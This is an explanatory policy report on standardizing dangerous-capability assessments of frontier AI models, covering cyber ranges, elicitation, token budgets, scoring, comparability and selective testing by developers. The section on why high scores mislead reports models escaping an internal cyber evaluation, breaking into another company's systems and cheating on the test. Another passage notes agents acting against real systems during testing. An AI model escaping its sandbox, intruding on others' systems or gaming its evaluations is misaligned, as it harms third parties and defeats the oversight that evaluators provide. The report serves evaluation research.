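# Whether to standardize dangerous capability assessment for frontier AI

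## What dangerous capability assessment involves and which parts could be standardized

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Dangerous capability assessment is the whole process of judging whether such a model could cause severe harm or enable someone else to cause it. Most assessors check whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it can automate AI research. Developers assess their own models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also run assessments.

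In September 2023, companies began to publish policies that tie such assessments to their decisions. METR, a nonprofit that itself tests models, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies are broadly similar. Nine set thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards, and seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. But they differ a good deal in which dangers they cover and how much ability they treat as dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and whose formal standards mostly date from before frontier models existed.

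People therefore disagree about whether everyone should use common methods. Almost any step of an assessment could be standardized, though, and people who argue about standardization often have different steps in mind.

### One assessment, from threat model to report

Hacking makes the best example, because the public evidence is richest there.

A dangerous capability assessment starts with a threat model, which states who could use the AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. The assessor has to choose an attacker, a target and the part of the attack that the AI would do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the attacker matters so much because a capability is dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor. The same capability can therefore help a novice, who lacks nearly everything an attack requires,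 more than a state agency that already employs experts.

Companies define dangerous hacking capability quite differently, as the policy texts that METR collected show. Amazon describes a model that could help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking discover and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. Meta describes a model that automatically breaks into a fully patched corporate network from end to end. Magic, a smaller developer, asks among other things whether the model cuts an expert's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. These definitions call for different experiments, since testing for Amazon's requires human participants, or at least a good argument for leaving them out, and testing for Meta's requires a network for the model to attack.

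Next come the tests. Nobody can find out whether a model could take down a power grid by letting it try, so assessors use tasks that stand in for the real harm. There are four common types:

- **Question sets** check knowledge. They are cheap, and software can usually score them.
- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a computer and let it work. In a capture-the-flag task it must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text; in a cyber range it attacks a whole simulated network.
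- **Uplift studies** compare people who have access to the model with people who have only, say, a search engine.
- **Red-teaming** sends in experts who probe the model as an adversary would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sorts methods in roughly this way in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers often combine methods. For example, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an assessment that used question sets, capture-the-flag tasks and expert red teams.

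The choice of test can determine how dangerous a model appears. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work. The two results are compatible, since writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills. But an assessor who had run only one of these studies would have formed a very different view of the danger depending on which one it was. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure.

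To test hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from capture-the-flag tasks, which test skills in isolation, to ranges, because a real attack chains dozens of steps together. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model was the first to complete it. Because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

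The assessor then has to get the model to do its best, which is called elicitation. This involves choosing the prompts, the tools, any fine-tuning and the computing budget, which assessors usually count in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Somebody must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse some requests, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Internet access is a difficult choice because real attackers have it, so a test that restricts it for safety may be less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access.

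Scoring requires judgment. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. An assessor could truthfully report that it solved the test, that it succeeded 30 percent of the time, or that it completed 69 percent of the steps. The best run matters most if one success would be a catastrophe, while the average is a better measure of reliability. Time and cost matter too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Leaving out unfinished runs is also a scoring choice, and a stricter assessor might count them as failures.

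A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level for cyber capability. The model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy mainly provides evidence about the second. OpenAI had other evidence about unknown flaws in real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing the model found such flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel, and built working exploits. Deciding how many systems count as "many" still requires judgement.

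Google DeepMind's threshold is of another kind. It depends on how much additional harm the model would be expected to cause, which a range cannot measure by itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack, $j$, as

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h_j$ the harm done by each success. The risk that the model adds is this quantity with AI minus the same quantity without it, summed over all routes. A range gives some evidence about $P_j$. It gives none about how many criminals would try or what a successful attack would cost the victims. The total also depends on the form of release, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. For such reasons one model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold,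 the level below Critical, and still fall short of Google DeepMind's.

The developer then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, often on incomplete evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model. A developer in that position can treat the threshold as crossed or keep testing. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical.

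Last, the developer reports the results, usually in a published "system card", and chooses which tests to include and how much to disclose about the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations that informed the Critical rating and for those that are merely informational. This is useful because readers could otherwise assume that every test listed informed the rating.

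### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

An assessment can pass a dangerous model as safe (a missed danger) or flag a model that lacks the dangerous capability (a false alarm). Missed dangers are harder to guard against. If a model breaks into a network, the assessor knows it can break into that network, but a failed attempt may only reflect the prompts, tools and budget used.

The token budget alone can change the result of an assessment. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could spend at least 10 million tokens per task. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For frontier models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model that AISI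 tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an assessor with a cap of 10 million would have reported that none of the models finished it. If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Running too few attempts can also hide a capability. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an assessor running ten attempts would see no successes with probability $(1-0.1)^{10}$, or about 35 percent. An attacker making fifty attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5 percent.

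The model itself also changes. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

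A low score is still some evidence that a model lacks a capability if the score has stopped rising as the budget grows and the assessor has tried hard with good tools. Comparison with an older model can also help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes assessments that check whether a new model scores consistently below an older one already judged safe to release. This doesn't require a claim about the most the new model could do, but both models must be tested consistently, and any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

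High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information there that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way does not measure what the test's designers intended, although the break-in itself was fairly strong evidence of hacking ability.

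### What a standard could cover, and how strictly

Each step above involves choices, and a standard could settle some of them while leaving others alone.

| Layer | What a common version would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of words such as "critical" or "uplift" | Every choice of method |
| Threat models | Which attackers, targets and attack steps to consider | How to test for them |
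| Tasks | The questions, networks or trials that every model faces | Budget, tools and scoring, unless the standard covers them too |
| Elicitation and scoring procedure | Token budgets, number of attempts, safeguards on or off, what counts as success | Which tasks to use |
| Thresholds | The level of capability or risk that calls for more safeguards | How to show that a model is below it |
| Reporting | What a published assessment has to disclose | How the assessor tests |

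Even the vocabulary would need standardizing, because developers define the same words differently. At OpenAI, a "Critical" model can attack hardened targets more or less alone. Microsoft's policy also uses the word for a model that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, gives a Critical rating only for a decisive contribution to severe harm that would have been impossible with an already released open model or with a frontier model lacking robust safeguards. Under that definition, a model could stop being Critical because a competitor released a dangerous one.

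Standards also vary in how binding they are, and voluntary guidance is the least binding. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. A law can go further by referring to a standard, so that following the standard helps a company show compliance, or it can impose a duty directly. How binding a requirement is does not determine how much it specifies. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own thresholds.

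Whether the standard is a common minimum or an exclusive method matters just as much. Under a common minimum, every developer must do certain things and may do more. Anterola and colleagues propose this kind of standard, with a shared floor and a shared way of measuring, and any company free to set stricter thresholds for itself. Under an exclusive method, only the prescribed test counts. Suppose a regulator adopts The Last Ones. A model that fails the range could still raise concern through other tests if the range is a minimum, but not if it is the exclusive method. In practice, a minimum can work like an exclusive method, because a developer short of time may do nothing more.

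So a person can consistently support a legal duty to report token budgets and oppose any prescribed test, which makes them neither simply for nor against standardization. The feasibility of standardization can differ even within a single layer. Anterola and colleagues examined only thresholds at three large developers. For cyber, they found a common threshold tractable at OpenAI's High level but not at its Critical level, for which neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent. For biology, they judged the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they arrived at a floor that fitted all three companies.

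### Who assesses frontier models in late 2026

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, often with private tests that outsiders cannot check. There is also a fairly small group of outside assessors. AISI tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the US standards institute, and changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI during 2026. The group also includes private contractors such as Irregular, which reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work but focus more on whether models behave as intended.

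These assessors already share a good deal, mostly tasks, suppliers and advice, though no one required them to. The two governments tested Kimi K3 together, using AISI's range and a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Irregular supplied the 50 capture-the-flag tasks in the Beam assessment, so two developers with different definitions of "Critical" have used the same contractor. The Frontier Model Forum circulates common practices among its members, and an international network of government institutes has published a best-practice document. Each company still sets its own thresholds and makes its own release decisions. The newest tests also don't reach every developer's models at the same time. AISI's announcement of 1 December covered Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, with models from other developers to follow.

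### The claims on each side

Supporters of common methods expect them to make scores comparable across companies' models. They also expect lower costs, since assessors would no longer build near-identical tests separately. Finally, they want a common minimum standard to stop developers from choosing whichever test makes their model look safest.

Critics reply that if assessors share a test, one flaw in it could cause them all to miss the same danger. Once a test is known and important, developers may optimize for it and models may learn to recognize it, until the score no longer measures the capability. Established developers and evaluators may write the standard around their own methods and leave newcomers to adapt. A standard may also lock in methods too early, in a field where AISI spent five months building its hardest range and models solved it the first time they tried.

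## How common methods make results comparable

Two models' scores are comparable if the gap between them comes from the models and not from how assessors tested them. Regulators need comparable scores to tell which company's model is better at hacking, and developers need them to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than their last one. The second comparison directly affects safety because an assessor may clear a new model for scoring below an older one. If assessors gave the older model a larger token budget, the new model could score lower and be cleared even though it is more capable.

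### What has to be held equal

Two assessments can differ in threat model, tasks, elicitation, scoring, model version and the model's safeguards, and a difference in any of these can change the score.

The threat model affects results indirectly, because assessors base most of their other choices on it. An assessor worried about a well-funded criminal group will allow a bigger computing budget than one worried about a lone amateur. The effect of the tasks is easier to see. In a joint government exercise described below, one model solved about two thirds of one set of capture-the-flag tasks and about a tenth of another.

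Scoring rules can matter nearly as much. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit more than one answer to each task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, counting any correct submission instead of only the first raised the average score by 17.3 points. The gain was 25.2 points when models were told after each submission whether it was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. This effect mixes scoring with elicitation, because the feedback also helps the model search. Two assessors could therefore both report "accuracy" for the same models and differ by 25 points.

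Even the model may differ between tests, because developers revise their models and several companies may host the same open model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its weights at lower precision. The network's ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU.

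Safeguards cause a different problem, because a refusal and a failure both score zero. If one company gives assessors a version without safeguards and its competitor does not, the competitor's model may look less capable only because it refuses more often. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists distinguishing refusal from inability as a good practice for comparing models. It also lists consistent prompting, checks for contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data) and comparing models at similar stages of development.

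A common method fixes choices such as the budget in advance, which helps more than disclosing them afterwards. A reader who learns that two assessors used different budgets knows not to compare their scores, but usually can't work out what either score would have been under the other's budget.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that model A solves 40 percent of 100 tasks and model B solves 55 percent. If the two results vary independently, the standard error of the difference is

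$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points. The gap of 15 points is only slightly more than two standard errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 29. So the gap is barely distinguishable from chance, and B could be marginally better than A or far better.

That calculation applies when the two models face separate samples of tasks. If they face the same tasks, an assessor can compare their results task by task, so neither model gains from drawing easier ones. In the most favourable case, where B solves everything that A solves and 15 tasks more, the standard error falls to about 3.6 points and the interval narrows to roughly 8 to 22 points. An assessor using separate samples would need about 380 tasks for each model to get the same precision. In practice, B would probably fail some tasks that A solves,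 so the benefit is usually smaller, but it is still a good reason to use common tasks.

What a score is meant to describe also matters. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger pool of questions like them. NIST analysed 22 models on three public benchmarks and noted that on one, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the larger pool. Assessors of dangerous capabilities normally want to know accuracy on the larger pool, since attackers won't confine themselves to the test's tasks.

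Models can also fail in different ways and still get the same average score. NIST found two groups of reasoning questions on which models averaged roughly 83 percent. On one group, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, while on the other they varied more on each question and less between questions. This difference would matter a good deal in a hacking test, because a model that fails every task 17 percent of the time can try again, but retrying would not help a model that always fails the same 17 percent of tasks.

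All these intervals describe chance variation within one test setup. Changing the setup can have a larger effect, which the intervals don't include.

### How much the setup can move a score

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. It tests reasoning, not hazards, so a high score is not evidence that a model is dangerous. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. This difference between two scores for the same model is about twice the gap between models A and B above.

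ARC Prize published a fuller breakdown for the previous model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
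|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points on the standard setup, but by about 3 on the adapted setup. Because the settings interact, a rule that fixed the reasoning effort but left memory open would have done little to make scores comparable.

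OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the 99.9 percent figure. Comparing that figure with a competitor's score on the standard setup would mean comparing two memory systems as well as two models. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, labelled, and doesn't regard either as wrong. The standard setup shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapted setup shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

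The same issue arises in hacking tests, because a long attack produces more text than a model can process at once. AISI gives models a tool that summarises their earlier work. An assessor who left the tool out would probably get lower scores on the longest tasks, which most resemble real attacks.

### Computing budgets in hacking tests

The best evidence about how setup affects dangerous capability results concerns the token budget. As the previous section described, a larger budget raised AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task that models can complete. The same research shows why unequal budgets make comparisons unreliable, and why budgets that are equal but small can too.

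AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. Single runs at the larger budget cost only around $10 on average and always less than $60, although the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats.

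Giving every model the same small token budget can understate them all and hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one, because models don't gain equally from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

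The token budget can also distort the apparent pace of progress. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that assessors should compare generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range and publish the whole curve of scores. Readers could then look up both models at whichever budget is relevant, which would partly solve the problem with disclosure. How much this helps depends on the subject. Raising the budget far beyond normal practice added about 12 points on difficult mathematics problems but only 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations, so a common budget would hardly matter for the medical test.

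The March work by AISI and Irregular is a small example of a comparison across laboratories. Each ran its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action by the model. Both found that newer models made more use of the extra budget. Independent methods can thus confirm a trend, and the agreement is more persuasive because the tasks were different. But a turn has no fixed length in tokens, and nobody could use the results to rank a model from one set against a model from the other.

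### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network has run joint exercises to find out which testing choices matter. The second covered testing in different languages, and the third, whose results appeared in July 2025, covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and findings of the third. It focuses mainly on method and does not name the models.

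The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. They gave two open models, "E" and "F", the 40 professional-level tasks in the Cybench benchmark and the 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark. All three started from a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then varied some settings while holding the rest constant. They tried different prompts, took tools away, doubled the token budget and changed the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is.

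The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any other setting. With the baseline prompt, Model E averaged 67.5 percent on Intercode and 10.5 percent on Cybench, and Model F averaged 56.5 percent and 8.2 percent. Of the other settings, only temperature had a significant effect in the institutes' statistical model, and only for Model E. When the institutes took away a tool, the agents mostly found workarounds, such as running Python through the command line.

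Extra tokens made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the AISI results, but the models probably explain the discrepancy. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget barely helped because it had been using its tokens unproductively. AISI dates the change to models released since November 2025, which can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In July 2025, the exercise would have given a network good evidence for a common cap of 2.5 million tokens, but that cap would have been too low before the end of the year.

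The other half of the exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Seah and colleagues describe borderline tasks on which assessors first had to agree what counted as a pass. For example, assessors might disagree about whether an agent behaves safely when it sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. An institute that considers this safe will report a different pass rate from one that doesn't, even if the agent's behaviour is identical.

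The exercise's statistical model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature but none for which institute ran the test, so it gives no estimate of how far two institutes would disagree if both followed the same written instructions. Standard-setters could use such an estimate to decide how detailed a common method has to be.

### Equal settings or best performance

The network's *Best Practice*, published a year after that exercise, splits comparability into two parts. Assessors should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference between scores may come from the judging. How they generate the outputs, including the prompts and settings, should depend on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for that model provides little information.

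The temperature result shows that giving every model the same settings can be unfair. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F was largely unaffected, perhaps because its other settings already limited its randomness. A standard that required a high temperature for all models would have understated only Model E's capabilities. In a dangerous capability assessment, that error could lead evaluators to miss a danger, and it would be harder to notice because the models were tested identically.

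On the other hand, if assessors tune everything separately for each model, a gap between two scores may only mean that one model's prompts were better engineered. These goals conflict because ranking models requires equal treatment, while deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires the best performance anyone can get out of it. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the network's members agree settings should fit the aim, but this principle gives no guidance when one test has to serve both aims.

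Assessors could equalise effort instead of prompts. They would give every model the same computing budget, or the same amount of staff time for tuning, and use whatever prompts and tools suited it best. But it is hard to decide how to measure effort. Equal numbers of tokens can cost very different sums on different models. Money is closer to the constraint that an attacker faces, and Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This would need to be measured again as prices change. Equal staff time would favour tests run by the developer, whose engineers know their model and would get more out of two weeks than an outside assessor.

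Tuning also uses up tasks. If assessors tune prompts on the same tasks they use for the final result, the score will be too high, so the network advises keeping the two sets separate and suggests reserving 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final result as a starting point. If 25 of the original 100 tasks were reserved, the standard error in the comparison of models A and B would double to about 14 points, almost as large as the gap between them. Assessors who want both good elicitation and a meaningful comparison need much larger sets of tasks.

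McFadyen and colleagues made the opposite compromise, running every model with the same simple tools and large budgets. They described the results as a lower bound on what elicitation could achieve, and said explicitly that comparability does not guarantee full elicitation. The most promising course for a standard may be to follow ARC Prize and run each model twice, once on a common setup for comparison and once on a setup tuned to the model for the decision about danger. This costs more, but it also helps show when the common setup needs updating. If tuned runs keep scoring far above common ones, the common setup is probably out of date.

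### Different attackers behind similar scores

Two assessments can use the same tasks, budget and scoring and still measure different dangers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or specify them inconsistently. Suppose two companies each report that their model gives "limited uplift" to people planning a biological attack. The first may have assumed a novice working alone, and the second a trained biologist with a laboratory. If so, the second company's model could still give novices a great deal of help.

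Zhang proposes that assessors describe the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The profile has six attributes, each with defined levels:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time available

A profile could settle several of the disputes above. Assessors could base the token budget on the attacker's money and the number of attempts on the time available. The profile could also help them decide whether to tell the model when it has succeeded. A hacker learns at once whether an exploit worked, so feedback is realistic in many hacking tests, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks. But Zhang built the scheme from published research on terrorism, biosecurity and hacking, not from trials with assessors, so it is unclear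 whether two assessors given the same profile would design similar tests. Not everyone accepts the premise, either. The network's members still list as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning explicit theories of how a measured characteristic could lead to real harm.

Sceptics of standardization make a more basic objection, that common numbers can give false confidence if the test lacks construct validity, because a shared scale looks authoritative whether or not it measures the danger. The network's own guidance warns that automatic scoring can lead assessors to favour abilities that software can easily mark. For instance, running the same virology quiz on every model would test knowledge of a protocol but not the ability to carry it out.

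In the joint exercise, Model E averaged higher than Model F on both hacking benchmarks, so an assessor using either one would have ranked the models the same way, though the evidence for that ranking was not conclusive. But a regulator with a danger threshold at 50 percent would have flagged both models on Intercode and neither on Cybench. This suggests that common methods are better suited to showing which model is more capable than to showing whether a model is dangerous. A shared test that is too easy or too hard may not change the ranking, but it will skew every judgement about the threshold in the same direction.

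## How a common minimum limits the choice of favourable tests

The joint exercise showed that the same model can cross a danger threshold on one hacking benchmark and stay far below it on another. If nobody tells a developer which benchmark to use, it has a commercial reason to prefer the one with the lower score, since safeguards cost money and delays lose customers. Favourable test selection means choosing the tests or settings that make a model look safest. A common minimum would take away some of these choices.

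### Where the choices arise

| Choice | A version that makes the model look safer | An innocent reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A benchmark so hard that the model fails most of it | The team already has it running |
| Elicitation | A small token budget and few attempts | Larger runs cost money and time |
| Comparison group | People who already have last year's model | Real attackers have it too |
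| Threshold | A reading of "meaningful uplift" that only expert-level help would satisfy | The policy's wording allows it |
| Moment of testing | An early version, before the last rounds of training | Testers need several weeks before launch |

Even when a developer measures everything correctly, the result can depend on which baseline it chooses. Anterola and colleagues use about $500 billion a year as the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that added $5 billion of harm would raise the smaller figure by 30 percent and the larger by 1 percent, so a developer whose threshold was "a 10 percent increase" could pass or fail depending on which figure it used.

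Selection is sometimes deliberate, as when a manager looks at four results and publishes one. It can also be unintentional. An engineer who gets an alarming score will probably look for a bug, while one who gets a reassuring score may well accept it. Even if every bug fixed is real, the team will find more of the errors that exaggerate danger than of those that hide it. Small choices also compound. If five of them each cut the measured success rate by a tenth, a model that should have scored 50 percent will score about 30 percent.

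Penalties may deter the manager but will do little about the drift, because nobody involved in it thinks they are doing anything wrong. Fixing the choices before anyone sees a result helps with both problems.

### The arithmetic of picking a test

Suppose that each of $k$ independent tests misses a dangerous model with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of them passes the model is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

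With $q = 0.2$ and $k = 4$, this is 59 percent. A developer that runs all four tests in private and publishes only the most reassuring result will therefore clear a dangerous model more often than not, even though each test is right about such models 80 percent of the time.

The formula holds only if the tests miss models independently of one another. If all four tests miss the same models, the developer gains nothing by choosing among them, and the figure stays at 20 percent.

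A rule that names one test in advance also brings the miss rate back to 20 percent. If every developer picked the most favourable result, even a poor test that missed half of all dangerous models would do better than free choice among the four good ones. But a careful developer would run all four and treat a model as dangerous if any test raised an alarm, so it would miss only $0.2^4$, or 0.16 percent, of dangerous models. If the rule made the named test exclusive and the careful developer dropped the other three, its miss rate would rise to 20 percent. On these numbers, an exclusive test reduces missed dangers overall only if more than about a third of developers select favourably. A common minimum avoids this increase in the careful developer's miss rate, provided that careful developers keep running their other tests.

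A developer that acts on every alarm will also act on false ones. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, a developer that runs four independent tests will get at least one false alarm on about 19 percent of harmless models. Developers therefore sometimes have good reason to set a result aside, but outsiders can't easily tell when the reason is merely convenient.

A developer can also take advantage of chance variation within a single test. In the earlier example, a model solves 40 percent of 100 tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points. If the developer repeats the assessment on four separate samples of tasks and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 35 percent.

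The best-known evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best of their scores would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

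The ranking measured which answers people preferred, so the study is not evidence that anyone has manipulated a dangerous capability assessment. Developers also have the opposite incentive on a weapons test, where they want a low score. But the study shows that developers will run many private trials and publish selectively when the rules permit it and the result matters commercially.

### How rigorous developers' own assessments are

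Outsiders know more about what developers have promised than about what they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

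The scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they graded written commitments, so a company with a vague policy could still test well. But a vague policy leaves room to choose favourable tests. Vagueness may even benefit a company under California's SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate.

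The thresholds often lack a stated basis. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, records in *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its "High" and "Critical" levels. Anterola and colleagues find the same problem across the industry.

Outsiders can at least check a public test, but a developer can choose one that has little to do with the hazard. In August 2025, xAI's framework addressed the risk of losing control of a model partly by requiring a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a public benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. Passing, even with a much stricter limit, would provide little evidence about whether the model could evade its operators, which is the harm in question. It would therefore fall well short of showing that the model is safe to deploy.

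Practice has since improved, but unevenly. In July 2026, the same institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed xAI among five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. The institute praises Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming, but judges that the frameworks as a group have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

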